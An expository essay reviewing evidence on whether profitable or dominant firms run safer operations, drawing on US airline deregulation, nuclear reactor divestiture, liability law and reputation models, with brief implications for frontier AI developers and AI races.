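# Do profitable or dominant firms run safer operations? Evidence from airlines and nuclear power, and its bearing on AI developers

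## The question, the two industries and how safety is measured

Economists have long asked whether a firm's finances or market position affect how safely it runs a hazardous technology. Much of the evidence comes from two American industries, scheduled airlines and nuclear power. Governments stopped setting fares for all interstate airlines and electricity prices for about half of the reactors, while federal agencies continued to enforce safety rules in both industries. This let researchers study whether safety changed when economic conditions changed.

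People debating this question tend to conflate three claims. The first is that profits improve safety, because a profitable firm maintains its equipment, trains its staff and replaces old machines, while a firm short of cash puts these things off. The second is that market concentration improves safety, because a firm with few rivals has less need to cut costs to keep its customers. The third is that a collective industry body improves safety, because firms use it to set standards for one another, inspect one another and penalise laggards. US reactor operators have done this since 1979 through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

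Profit, market dominance and shared standards don't always occur together, but claims about them are easy to confuse because people usually picture a dominant firm as rich, and a handful of rich firms as able to agree readily on standards. A monopoly may earn very little if the state caps its prices, an airline with a dozen competitors can have an excellent year, and an industry body can bind poor members as well as rich ones. The claims also lead to different policies. If safety depends on money, a regulator should watch the accounts of struggling firms. If it depends on concentration, there is a safety case for allowing mergers. If it depends on peer inspection, neither measure may be necessary.

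The distinction now matters for artificial intelligence. A tax on large training runs, or a rule requiring developers to pay for extensive testing, makes the most capable systems more expensive to build. Some frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability) might drop out, leaving fewer and perhaps richer ones. Some people would count this as a safety gain beyond the direct effect of the tax or rule. That conclusion holds only if profit or a lack of rivals makes firms more careful, and if the surviving developers end up richer. They might not, since they have to pay the tax too.

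### Airlines before and after 1978

Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled the fares and routes of US interstate airlines. Airlines could not compete on price, so they competed on service, as Rose recounted in *Fear of Flying?* (1991), a review of the economics of airline safety. Economic deregulation in 1978 ended government control of fares and entry but left the safety rules unchanged. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to inspect airlines and enforce standards.

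If airlines had competed on service only because regulation kept them from competing on price, service would get worse once fares were deregulated, and passengers noticed that in some respects it did. This raised the worry that safety had deteriorated too, since passengers can hardly see that part of quality. Advocates of a return to regulation argued that competition had squeezed profit margins and forced airlines to "cut corners".

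That argument assumes that competition lowers profits and that lower profits worsen safety, and each claim needs separate evidence. Even if profitable airlines have fewer accidents, that does not settle whether deregulation was a mistake, as Rose (1990) notes in *Profitability and Product Quality*, a statistical study of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. The answer also depends on how deregulation affected profits and whether airlines were providing too little or too much safety before deregulation.

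Besides increasing competition, the reform changed which airlines were operating. Nine of the 35 airlines were new entrants, meaning they began scheduled interstate service after 1978. Eleven of the 35 left the industry before 1986, most through merger or acquisition.

### Reactors before and after the sales

For their first four decades, US nuclear plants belonged to regulated utilities. Each utility had the exclusive right to supply electricity in its area, and in exchange state commissions and a federal energy commission closely regulated its rates. Because rates were based on costs, a utility that ran its reactor badly could expect to recover much of the expense from its customers. The economist Catherine Hausman describes the utility's incentive to run the reactor well as "muted". Federal laws passed in 1978 and 1992 opened the way to competition, and many states adopted it in the late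 1990s.

Price-regulated utilities then sold or transferred reactors to companies that sell power at market prices, a change called divestiture. A plant that earns the wholesale market price is called a merchant plant. Davis and Wolfram (2011) report in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that almost half of the country's 103 reactors were sold. According to Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, some policymakers at the time feared that the buyers would ignore safety, while others expected better management to improve it.

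The nuclear reform's effect on safety is easier to estimate than the airline reform's. Half of the reactor fleet stayed under price regulation, so researchers can account for trends common to all reactors by comparing the change at the sold plants with the change at the others. The 1978 airline reform applied to every interstate airline at once, so there is no comparison group. Researchers have to guess how accident rates would have moved without the reform, usually by extending the earlier trend.

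The sales are less useful for telling the three claims apart, because reactor ownership became more concentrated while owners lost protection from competitors. Most of the old utilities owned one or two reactors, but by 2011 the three largest companies controlled more than a third of US nuclear capacity. The old utilities had been monopolists in their own territories, whereas the new companies with large fleets competed against coal and gas plants in a wholesale market. If safety improved after the sales, that cannot simply count as evidence for the benefits of market power.

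The safety regulator throughout was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory duties in 1975. The NRC does not normally deal with electricity prices. But according to its *Fact Sheet on Effects of Electric Utility Deregulation* (2004), it had to ensure that economic pressure did not erode safety margins, and it required owners who had left rate regulation to meet additional financial tests. Few regulators can match the threat the NRC holds over plants. According to its *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, it can order a plant to shut down, and it stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating site.

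Researchers often treat this regulator as a constant, which is mostly fair. But the NRC introduced its present system of inspections and performance indicators, the Reactor Oversight Process, in 2000, and the median sale took place in 2001. A simple before-and-after comparison of the sold plants would therefore mix the effects of the two changes. Comparing them with unsold plants largely avoids the problem, since the new system applied to those plants too.

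The other reservation is that findings from the 2000s describe merchant owners under the older NRC, and they may not hold now that the agency is changing. *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026) describes an agency under orders to rewrite its regulations wholesale. In 2025 the NRC lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff, and the president dismissed a sitting commissioner for the first time in the agency's history.

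### Measuring profit and concentration

The usual measure of profitability in the airline studies is the operating margin, which is profit before interest and tax divided by revenue. An airline with revenue of $100 million and operating expenses of $95 million has a margin of 5%. Rose counts depreciation, the yearly loss in value of aircraft and equipment, as an expense, so her measure is closer to profit than to cash in hand. She also compares each year's accidents with the previous year's margin. A crash reduces profits through repairs, claims and lost passengers, so if she had used the same year's margin, low profits caused by accidents could have been mistaken for a cause of them.

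For market concentration the standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all firms. Four firms with 25% each give

$$25^2 + 25^2 + 25^2 + 25^2 = 2{,}500.$$

If one of the four has 70% and the others 10% each, the index is

$$70^2 + 10^2 + 10^2 + 10^2 = 5{,}200.$$

Both markets have the same number of firms, but squaring gives extra weight to the big firm. A market with only one firm scores the maximum, 10,000. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* classifies markets between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and those above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Both examples score well above 1,800.

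The index depends on how the market is defined. An airline may have a small share of national traffic but almost all the flights between two particular cities. A company's share of the nation's nuclear capacity is a poor guide to its power over prices, since buyers of electricity do not much care what kind of plant it came from.

### Why rare accidents make weak statistics

In US aviation data, an accident is an event that involves death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft between boarding and the time everyone has got off. The count therefore includes both a crash with no survivors and a flight on which turbulence seriously injures one passenger. Rose's main measure combines fatal and non-fatal accidents, partly because the same underlying failures probably cause both and partly because there are so few fatal ones. Her airlines each averaged 0.165 fatal accidents a year,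 or about one every six years, and 1.348 accidents of all kinds a year.

With so few accidents, an individual airline's accident rate can vary widely from one period to another. World Airways, which appears in Rose's data as World Airlines, had two accidents between 1981 and 1985, but it flew so little that its rate was above 51 per million departures. The next highest rate among the airlines in the comparison was 12.5. One accident fewer would have halved World's rate, so these figures are not enough to conclude that it was four times as dangerous as the next airline.

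Pooling many airlines helps, though less than one might expect. Rose's central estimate is that a difference of one standard deviation in operating margin (7.6 percentage points) goes with a 7.4% difference in the accident rate. Suppose a researcher wants to detect a difference of that size in the accident rate between two groups of airlines that make the same number of flights, one group more profitable than the other. By convention, the researcher accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance (called 80% power) of finding the difference if it is real.

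If accidents strike independently, the count in each group follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. The logarithm of the ratio between the two counts then has a variance of about $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of accidents in each group. The two conventions together require the true difference to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times the standard error, which gives

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{(\ln 0.926)^2} = \frac{15.68}{0.00591} \approx 2{,}650.$$

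So the researcher needs about 2,650 accidents in each group, or 5,300 in all. Thirty-five airlines with 1.348 accidents a year each would take about 112 years to produce that many, or more than 900 years if only fatal accidents are counted. Large differences are far easier to detect. A few dozen accidents in each group are enough to find a halving of the rate.

Rose had 726 airline-years of data, or roughly 980 accidents at the average rate. Her model uses the full range of margins, from heavy losses to large profits, instead of sorting airlines into two groups, so it extracts more information from each accident. By the same arithmetic, it would need about 1,400 accidents for 80% power, and more once other influences on safety are included. Even with thirty years of data on most of the large US carriers, an effect of this size is therefore at the limit of what anyone could detect. Earlier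 studies, which followed fewer airlines over shorter periods, found no significant link between profit and accidents, but Rose points out that they had little chance of finding one.

Small samples can also mislead in the opposite direction. When data are thin, only large estimates reach statistical significance, so significant estimates tend to exaggerate the true effect.

Nuclear power is the extreme case. No US reactor has melted down since the sales began, so counting meltdowns can't show whether sold or unsold plants are safer.

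### Incidents, shutdowns and what gets reported

The natural remedy is to count incidents, which are more common. In aviation, an incident is a hazardous event that falls short of an accident, such as a near collision in the air. In the early 1980s, the airlines Rose studied had about 87 reported incidents and three accidents per million departures. At those rates, it takes about 880 million departures to collect 2,650 accidents, but only about 30 million to collect 2,650 incidents.

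Accidents are hard to hide, but an incident often enters the record only if the airline reports it. Suppose one airline has 100 incidents and reports 90, while another of the same size has 150 and reports 75. The second would look safer in the records. Rose raises this possibility, noting that safety-conscious airlines may report a larger share of their incidents than careless ones. Her data also contain a sign of uneven reporting. Other things equal, international flights had only 1% to 5% as many recorded incidents as domestic ones. She doubts that international flights were that much safer, and suspects that events outside US airspace often went unreported.

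Incident counts also reflect factors that airlines do not control. Many near collisions are the fault of air traffic controllers. In the mid-1980s, new software began to report automatically when two aircraft came too close together, which apparently raised the number of recorded near collisions whether or not flying had become more dangerous.

Random errors in incident reporting make an estimate less precise but don't bias it. Rose removes much of the other error by comparing each airline with its own average and allowing for changes that affect all airlines in a given year, so an airline that always reports half of its incidents causes no difficulty. The remaining problem is that an airline's reporting habits may change with its profits. If airlines report less when money is short, they will look safer as they become poorer, and a real link between low profit and danger will look weaker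 than it is or disappear. Rose thinks this is the more likely direction of error for small and medium-sized airlines, but she couldn't check this because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported.

Nuclear researchers mostly measure safety by initiating events, which are unplanned emergency shutdowns of a reactor, known to engineers as scrams. The NRC's definition of an initiating event also includes large unplanned changes in power. The NRC reports scrams per 7,000 hours of operation, roughly a year's operation for a typical plant, so that a reactor does not look safer because it stood idle. Two scrams give a rate of 1.75 if the reactor ran for 8,000 hours and 2.5 if it ran for 5,600. A scram is much harder to conceal than a near collision because inspectors are on site and the plant suddenly goes off the grid.

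The number of scrams is still an ambiguous measure of safety. The NRC's count includes shutdowns that operators trigger by hand, so a cautious crew that stops the reactor at the first hint of trouble can score worse than a crew that keeps it running. Hausman (2014), in a plain-language account of her study, lists the other measures she examined, which were fires, serious enforcement actions by the NRC, and workers' radiation doses. She grants that the most important risk, a catastrophe, can't be measured directly, and that researchers assume these lesser events rise and fall with it. That assumption is reasonable where both have the same causes, such as poor maintenance or badly trained staff. It is weaker for a hazard like a flood higher than the plant's defences, because decades of scram data may show no sign of that risk.

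## Why profit and market power could raise or lower safety spending

Accident data are thin, so it helps to know beforehand what patterns to look for. Economists have offered several reasons why a firm's finances or market position might affect how careful it is. These reasons don't all predict the same effect, but they all start from the firm's decision about how much to spend on preventing accidents.

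### The firm's choice and society's

Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, a book chapter on why airlines rarely compete on safety, writes an airline's safety costs as the sum of two parts. Let $S$ be the probability that a flight ends safely, $e(S)$ the cost of prevention per flight, and $D$ the cost of a crash to the airline. The expected cost per flight is then

$$e(S) + (1-S)D.$$

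Each further gain in safety costs more than the last, because airlines take the most cost-effective precautions first. The sum of prevention and crash costs is therefore lowest where the last dollar of prevention saves one dollar of expected crash costs, or $e'(S) = D$. Even an airline indifferent to its passengers would lose money by spending less than this. It will spend more only if passengers pay for the extra safety or a regulator requires it.

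$D$ covers only the costs the airline bears, such as the lost aircraft, compensation, higher insurance premiums and passengers who stay away. The best level of safety for society is where $e'(S) = H$, where $H$ is the harm to everyone. If $D$ is smaller than $H$, an airline that considers only its own costs chooses too little safety.

Suppose the operator of a hazardous plant can spend $10m a year to cut the yearly probability of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. If an accident would cost the firm $1.5bn, the measure saves it an average of $15m a year, so it spends the money. If the plant instead belonged to a firm worth only $600m, that firm couldn't lose more than it has, so the measure would save it at most $6m a year and it wouldn't spend the money. If an accident does $5bn of total harm, the measure is worth $50m a year to society, whoever owns the plant.

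In this example, the measure is worth its cost only to a firm with more than $1bn to lose. Raising the poorer firm's value from $600m to $900m would therefore not change its decision, but raising it to $1.1bn would. Even the richer firm spends too little on safety. Spending a further $12m a year to cut the probability from 1% to 0.5% would save society $25m but the firm only $7.5m, so the firm would refuse.

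Insurers, employees and regulators also push firms towards safety. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, points out that insurers have reason to charge risky airlines more, and that pilots and cabin crew, who fly more than anyone, resist safety cuts or demand higher pay for the danger. Regulators set minimum standards. Rose later noted that market incentives alone decide safety spending only where the official standard is lower than what the airline would choose anyway. Where the standard is higher, whether the airline complies depends on the cost, how likely inspectors are to catch violations and how large the penalties are.

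### Firms that cannot raise the money

The simplest way profit could raise safety spending is by easing a shortage of cash. If borrowing were easy, a firm short of cash would take out a loan for a worthwhile safety measure, and its profits would not matter. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988), in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, explained why outside money often costs more than a firm's own profits. Selling shares involves fees, which in the early 1970s ranged from about 4% of the proceeds for issues above $100m to 14% for those under $1m. US taxes also favoured keeping profits in the firm. Most importantly, managers know more about a firm's prospects than outsiders do, so investors who fear a bad deal ask for better terms or refuse to invest.

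They tested this on 422 US manufacturers from 1970 to 1984, grouped by the share of profit each firm kept rather than paid out as dividends. The 49 firms in the top group kept 94% of their profits on average, while the 334 mature firms kept 58%. After allowing for stock investors' view of each firm's opportunities, an extra dollar of cash flow went with 46 cents more investment at the firms in the top group and 23 cents more at the mature firms. If outside money were cheap, investment should have responded to cash in the same way in both groups. For 1970–75, when investors knew least about the younger firms, the figures were 67 and 25 cents.

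Some of this correlation may have nothing to do with credit. Cash flow also rises when a firm's prospects improve, and share prices may not capture all of the improvement, especially for young firms that are hard to value. The study also covered investment in plant and equipment in general, not safety. But a firm short of cash is likely to cut safety spending, because it must pay for safety now to prevent an accident that might never have happened anyway. A firm that would otherwise miss its payroll might value a dollar today at $1.60. For that firm, the $10m measure effectively costs $16m, which is more than the $15m it saves.

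Low profits seem to have led some US railroads to spend less on safety. According to Savage (2003), in *Deregulation and Safety*, a federal commission controlled railroads' prices and made it hard for them to close loss-making lines, while trucks, pipelines and barges competed for their traffic. Several railroads went bankrupt. Others cut spending on their track, and broken rails caused more derailments. After a 1980 law freed most prices, railroads spent more on track, and by the early 2000s the rate of accidents due to track defects was a quarter of its 1978 peak. Government inspections increased at almost the same time, so Savage could not separate their effect from that of deregulation. Safety regulators attributed the improvement to railroads finally having the money to do what inspectors asked. If they were right, enforcement works better on firms that can afford to comply.

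Many railroads were poor even though the commission's rules protected them from competition by limiting entry and keeping them from undercutting one another.

### Firms with little to lose

A firm may have the money for safety and still prefer not to spend it. Under limited liability, its owners can lose no more than the firm is worth, which is why the $600m firm in the example refused. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause, such as an electric utility with $100m in assets whose nuclear plant could cause billions of dollars of damage. The utility would lose the same $100m in any disaster that caused more damage than that. It may therefore invest too little in safety, and may also build a plant that it should not have built.

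How strongly assets affect care depends on the law. Under strict liability a firm pays for any accident it causes, and in Shavell's model the poorest firms take no care, while other firms take more care the more assets they have. Under a negligence rule a firm pays only if it took less care than courts require, which gives poorer firms a stronger incentive to take care. Suppose that courts require the $10m measure and that everything the $600m firm could lose would go on damages. Buying the measure now frees the firm from liability. Without it, the firm faces a 2% chance of losing $600m, an expected loss of $12m a year, so it spends the $10m. This works only if a court can tell afterwards how careful the firm was, which is easier for a missing valve than for poor training.

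Insurance can strengthen or weaken a firm's reason to be careful. If insurers can observe a firm's precautions and set premiums accordingly, compulsory full cover makes the firm act as though it would bear the whole loss. If they can't, the firm has less reason to be careful, because the insurer pays. Poor firms also have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 could owe $100,000, so seven-tenths of the premium would cover harm the person would never have had to pay for.

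Governments can instead require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that asset requirements and compulsory insurance may both improve care, but may also keep out some firms with few assets that ought to be allowed to operate. An industry under such a rule could therefore become both safer and more concentrated. The safety gain would come from each firm having more to lose, and the smaller number of competitors would be a side effect.

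Debt makes the problem worse, because shareholders own only what is left after the firm has paid its lenders. If the $600m is the value of the firm's assets and the firm owes $550m, shareholders have $50m at risk and the safety measure saves them only $0.5m a year. Close to bankruptcy, they have almost nothing to lose. Jeremy Bulow and John Shoven (1978) and Devra Golbe (1981) modelled how this changes shareholders' willingness to take risks. A failing airline might cut maintenance and gamble that no crash occurs before business improves. Shareholders keep the firm if the gamble succeeds, but lenders and victims bear most of the loss if it fails.

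Rose's 1987 paper gives two reasons why a failing airline might not gamble with safety. First, bankruptcy can itself be costly, so firms have a reason to avoid anything that makes it more likely. Second, failing airlines usually found a buyer instead of selling off their aircraft piecemeal, and a crash would damage the airline's name and lower the price a buyer would pay.

Gambling and a shortage of cash would look much alike in accident data, since both make unprofitable firms more dangerous, but they call for different remedies. A loan lets a firm that is short of cash maintain its machines, whereas it adds to the debt that tempts a firm to gamble.

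### The cap on nuclear liability

The Price-Anderson Act, the US law on insurance for nuclear accidents, caps what a reactor owner owes the public, which puts even a rich owner partly in the position of a poor one. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) describes how the law worked at the time. Private insurance covered the first $160m of harm outside the plant. If the harm exceeded that, the owners of all the roughly 100 reactors paid up to $5m per reactor, which added up to $500m. The owner, the builders and the suppliers owed the public nothing for harm above $660m. Congress has since raised these amounts.

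Under the 1987 rules, if an accident had done $5bn of harm to the public, victims or taxpayers would have borne $4.34bn of it. The owner of the damaged reactor would have paid $5m, the same as every other reactor owner. But the cap did not limit the owner's own losses, which can exceed the public's, as they did after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The clean-up alone was estimated to cost $1bn, and state regulators stopped the company from earning a return on the plant while it stood idle.

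Dubin and Rothwell modeled how the shared charge affected safety. After Three Mile Island, the NRC told owners to install new emergency systems but set no deadline. Owners were tempted to wait because the equipment became cheaper as other plants adopted it. Dubin and Rothwell assumed that the systems initially cost $17m and cut the yearly probability of an accident from 0.03% to 0.027%.

| Charge per reactor after an accident | Discount for owners who have installed the systems | Years until the owner installs them |
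|---|---|---|
| $5m | None | 3.81 |
| $65m | None | 3.58 |
| $65m | 30% | 1.65 |

Multiplying the charge by thirteen brings installation forward by less than three months, while the discount more than halves the wait. With a flat charge, an owner who installs the systems gains only from the slightly lower chance of an accident at its own plant, whereas the discount saves it money after an accident at any of the hundred reactors. These results are calculated from assumed costs and probabilities, not observed behaviour, but they suggest that making a firm's liability depend on its own precautions can matter more than increasing it.

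State price regulation also affected these incentives, in opposite ways. Utilities that could charge customers for the costs of an accident had less reason to prevent one, but those that could charge for safety equipment installed it sooner. A merchant plant can't count on recovering either cost, so we can't predict from theory alone whether selling reactors to merchant owners would make them safer.

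### Reputation and future profits

Passengers can't inspect an airline's maintenance, so an airline could charge the usual fare, cut its safety spending and keep the difference until someone noticed. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981) argued that firms resist this temptation if honest business is profitable enough. In a simple version of their argument, a firm with a good name earns an extra profit of $\pi$ a year, the interest rate is $r$, and cheating brings a one-off gain of $G$ but ends the extra profit for good. The firm stays honest if

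$$\frac{\pi}{r} > G.$$

If a firm's good name earns it an extra $20m a year and the interest rate is 10%, the name is worth $200m, and the firm would not sacrifice it to gain $90m by cheating. If competition cuts the extra profit to $5m a year, the name is worth only $50m, and the firm would gain more by cheating. Buyers who understand this will distrust a price that seems too low to make the firm's good name worth protecting.

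In a model by Carl Shapiro (1983), customers assume that every new firm is bad. A good entrant must therefore charge the price of a bad one at first and recover its early losses later through higher prices. A safe firm's high margin may be the return on this early investment in its reputation rather than a sign of market power. Savage's 2003 paper describes two kinds of entrant that don't make this investment. "Fly-by-night" firms intend to leave before customers discover that they are unsafe. Inexperienced firms mean well and know what training and equipment cost, but they underestimate what crashes will cost them years later.

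Debt weakens a firm's incentive to protect its reputation. Vojislav Maksimovic and Sheridan Titman (1991) showed how a firm under financial pressure may lower quality to meet its short-term needs. The firm saves money immediately, but customers discover the lower quality later, when creditors may own the firm.

An accident can threaten a firm's future profits even if customers learn nothing from it, because the firm may lose its licence or its only plant. Market power can make those profits larger, which is the best theoretical argument that concentration improves safety. If a merger raised the value of the $600m firm to $1.5bn, and an accident would destroy all of that value, the firm would buy the $10m measure. Savage makes a related point that before deregulation, limits on entry led existing transport firms to expect to stay in business, which gave them a reason to protect their reputations.

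The argument that profits encourage safety assumes that an accident would destroy those profits and that a careful firm can expect to earn them. But a monopolist whose customers have nowhere else to go may keep its profits after an accident. And if most of the profit goes to whichever firm finishes first, as in some models of AI races, a larger profit gives firms a reason to hurry.

This argument depends on expected profit, but the airline studies mostly measure past profit. An airline that has had a terrible year but has excellent prospects should be careful if safety depends on future profits, and may be careless if it depends on cash on hand.

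### What crashes cost airlines

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so the fall after a crash roughly measures the penalty to its owners. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found that an airline's shares fell by only about 1% on average after fatal US accidents from 1962 to 1985. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, put that loss at $4.5m. Insurance paid most of the direct costs. Airlines can't insure against losing customers, but Borenstein and Zimmerman found little or no loss of demand before deregulation and only weak signs of a loss afterwards.

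For the later crashes, they estimated that an airline lost 10% to 15% of one month's traffic in total. Moses and Savage value 15% of a month's revenue at about $40m for an average-sized jet airline, about nine times the fall in share value. Lost revenue isn't all lost profit, but an airline saves little by flying emptier planes, so at least one of the estimates is probably wrong. The estimate of lost traffic comes from 13 crashes and is very imprecise.

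Investors seem to react more when the airline is to blame. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989) found that airlines' share prices fell by about 2.3% over two days after 34 crashes caused by pilot error. *Flight Equity* (1987), a report on similar research in the magazine *Regulation*, gives a similar figure of 2.4%, or $7.3m per crash, and no reaction to other crashes. Mitchell and Maloney's estimate for the 22 crashes where the airline was not at fault was about half as large, but so imprecise that the two groups might not differ. In a later study of 138 US accidents from 1962 to 2003, share prices fell by about 2.8% on the first day after a major crash.

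These penalties are small. If a crash costs shareholders $7.3m, a measure that lowers the yearly probability of one by a percentage point saves them $73,000 a year on average. The harm to others is far greater. Salon's *An American Airlines jet crashed but the company's stock didn't* (2025) puts payments to victims' families at $2.4m to $4.1m per passenger, so a crash that kills 100 people would cost at least $240m in compensation, paid mostly by insurers. The shareholders' losses are in older dollars, but inflation explains only a small part of the gap.

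Insurers could close some of the gap by charging careless airlines more. Mitchell and Maloney estimated that higher premiums explained a third to a half of the fall in share value after pilot-error crashes. Yet Moses and Savage report that premiums usually depend on the whole industry's record instead of the individual airline's. Both could be true if insurers raise an airline's premiums after a crash but do not detect the carelessness that precedes it.

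Reputation may encourage safety even when share prices fall only slightly after an accident. Passengers know that even a careful airline will occasionally crash, so they may learn little from one accident. An airline they discovered to be reckless might lose far more, and fear of that could keep airlines careful. Savage notes that some airlines with notoriously bad records have had to shrink or close. The small average fall in share prices is consistent with either a strong deterrent that airlines rarely trigger or passengers who hardly notice accidents. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, are more sceptical. They found large movements in share prices after accidents but attributed them to short-term trading, which they thought gave airlines no direct motive to improve safety.

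### Having few rivals, or none

Even if a monopolist has more to lose from an accident, it may have less to gain from offering good quality. Michael Spence (1975) showed that a monopolist chooses quality based on how much it matters to the customers closest to leaving, while society should count the benefit to all customers. Suppose half of an airline's passengers would pay $40 more for a safer flight, the other half would pay only $10 more, and the improvement costs $20 per passenger. The improvement is worth making, since passengers value it at $25 on average. But if the less interested half are already paying the most they would accept, an airline that charges everyone the same fare can add only $10 without losing them, so it doesn't make the improvement. If the passengers closest to leaving were instead the ones who cared most about safety, the monopolist might provide too much. In theory,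 then, a monopolist will probably choose the wrong level of quality, but it could be either too low or too high.

Having two firms in a market does not guarantee that both are careful either. In Savage's model of two airlines on one route, each earns more if its safety level differs from its rival's, because similar airlines have to compete on price. One airline becomes safer and more expensive than the other, and both margins grow as the difference widens. Savage does not think mainstream airlines behave like this. Passengers can't tell which of them is safer, so an airline that paid for extra safety could not charge more for it.

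Accidents can also hurt other firms in the industry. Savage cites a study of Taiwan from 1981 to 1999 in which a crash reduced the airline's monthly traffic by about 22% for two and a half months and temporarily reduced its rivals' traffic by 5%. US estimates of the effect on rivals are close to zero and very uncertain.

When an accident would frighten customers away from the whole industry, concentration gives firms a reason to be more careful. Suppose an accident would cost a plant's owner $600m and each of four rivals $200m, and a $10m safety measure would cut the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The measure would reduce the owner's expected losses by only $6m, so the owner wouldn't buy it. A company that owned all five firms would lose $1.4bn in an accident, so the measure would reduce its expected losses by $14m and it would buy it. Separate firms might get a similar result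 by policing one another, as US reactor operators have tried to do.

The effect reverses if customers respond to an accident by switching to rivals, because merging with one of those rivals reduces the airline's loss. Suppose an accident would cost an airline $1.2bn, of which $400m is business that moves to a competitor. On its own, the airline gains $12m from the measure, which is more than the price, so it buys it. If it merges with that competitor, it keeps the $400m and gains only $8m from the measure, which is less than the price, so it doesn't buy it.

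### What each explanation predicts

Rose calls theories linking finances to safety "only suggestive" because none shows that the effects are large enough to matter. In some models she mentions, profit and safety may be correlated although neither affects the other, because some firms choose to sell a safe, expensive product and others a cheap, riskier one. The table shows how each explanation predicts safety will change when the condition in a column heading increases and other things stay the same.

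| Explanation | Profit | Debt | Concentration | Ease of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of cash or credit | Safer, mainly at firms that can't easily borrow | Less safe once the firm can borrow no more | No effect unless profits change | Less safe if entrants are short of cash |
| Limited liability and gambling near bankruptcy | Safer, mainly at firms close to insolvency | Less safe | Safer only if firms have more to lose | Less safe if entrants have few assets |
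| Reputation | Safer if the profit depends on a good name | Less safe | Unclear: more profit to protect, but customers have fewer alternatives | Less safe if entrants are inexperienced or plan to leave early |
| Future profits at stake | Safer if the profit is expected to last | Less safe, since lenders bear part of the loss | Safer if an accident would end the profits | Less safe if it erodes future profits |
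| Monopolist's choice of quality | No direct effect | No direct effect | Either direction | Either direction |
| Effect of accidents on rivals | No direct effect | No direct effect | Safer if customers avoid the whole industry, less safe if they switch to rivals | The reverse of concentration |

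## Profit margins and accident rates at individual airlines

Under most of these explanations, an airline should become safer as it earns more. Rose tested this in a 1990 study of 35 large US airlines, and most later researchers have either used her method or disputed it.

### Rose's estimate

Rose assumed that every flight has some small chance of an accident, which depends on the airline's circumstances that year. If airline $i$ makes $D_{it}$ thousand flights in year $t$, the expected number of accidents is

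$$E(n_{it}) = D_{it}\,\exp(\beta m_{i,t-1} + \gamma z_{it} + \tau_t).$$

Here $m_{i,t-1}$ is the airline's operating margin in the previous year, and $\tau_t$ covers anything that affects all airlines in a given year, such as better air traffic control. $z_{it}$ stands for operating conditions: the average length of the airline's flights, the miles it has flown since 1954, its share of international flights and whether it is based in Alaska. The actual number of accidents follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the expected number.

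Because of the exponential, $\beta$ is roughly the percentage change in the accident rate for each extra percentage point of margin. Rose's estimate is −0.969, so an extra point of margin was associated with about a 1% lower accident rate the following year, and a 7.6-point rise with her figure of 7.4%. A reduction of that size would take an airline with the average accident rate of 1981–86 from 3.42 accidents per million departures to 3.17, or one fewer accident in every four million flights.

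The standard error is 0.537, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −2.02 to 0.08. Over that range, a 7.6-point rise in margin is associated with anything from 14% fewer accidents to very slightly more. The result therefore narrowly fails to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The effect of profitability is also small compared with the others in the model. Alaskan airlines had about three and a half times as many accidents per flight as comparable airlines elsewhere, and a 350-mile increase in an airline's average flight length was associated with 28% more accidents. Even a change from a 5% loss to a 10% profit was associated with only about 14% fewer accidents.

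Profit may affect fatal accidents more than accidents overall. In her 1991 review, Rose estimates that a five-point rise in margin reduces accidents of all kinds by about 5% and fatal ones by more than 15%. But her data included only about 120 fatal accidents, so the second figure is much less certain.

### More money or better managers

Capable managers may be good at both making profits and maintaining planes. Profitable airlines would then have fewer accidents even if the money itself didn't improve safety. Suppose airline A usually earns a margin of 8% and has two accidents per million flights, while airline B usually earns 1% and has five. We can't tell from this whether B would be safer if it had more money.

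Rose therefore estimated the model again with airline fixed effects, which give each airline its own long-run accident rate. This removes the comparison between A and B, so the estimate now depends on whether each airline has more accidents than usual after years when it earned less than usual. If lasting differences in management had produced the original result, the link should have shrunk or disappeared. Instead, it became stronger and the estimate became more precise.

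The same test is evidence against the idea that safe airlines are profitable simply because passengers pay more to fly with them. That could explain why one airline earns more than another, but not why an airline has more accidents after its own less profitable years.

But fixed effects can't control for changes in an airline's management. An airline may have several chief executives over thirty years, and one who restores its profits may also tighten its maintenance. Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, in *Flying safe* (2025), compared airlines in seventy countries from 1990 to 2016, allowing for their financial health. Airlines had more accidents if their directors were less qualified, busier or replaced more often. Airlines whose chief executives had served longer had fewer accidents, though perhaps partly because a bad crash can end a chief executive's career. So management may explain some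 of the link that Rose found within airlines.

### Accidents as a cause of low profits

Rose compared accidents with the previous year's profit margin, but low profits could still precede an accident without causing it. For example, an accident in 1975 might cut an airline's profits that year, and the same underlying problem might cause another accident in 1976.

This probably explains little of her result. After controlling for the variables in her model, Rose found that an unusually bad year for accidents only very weakly predicted another (a coefficient of 0.076). Most accidents in her data were not fatal, and insurers paid most of the direct costs of even the fatal ones, so few accidents can have reduced an airline's margin by much.

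*Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents* (Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez, 2024) provides a more direct test, using data on 94 US passenger airlines from 1991 to 2018. It found no sign that past accidents helped to predict later profits (p = 0.89), though with so few accidents, such a test could easily miss a small effect.

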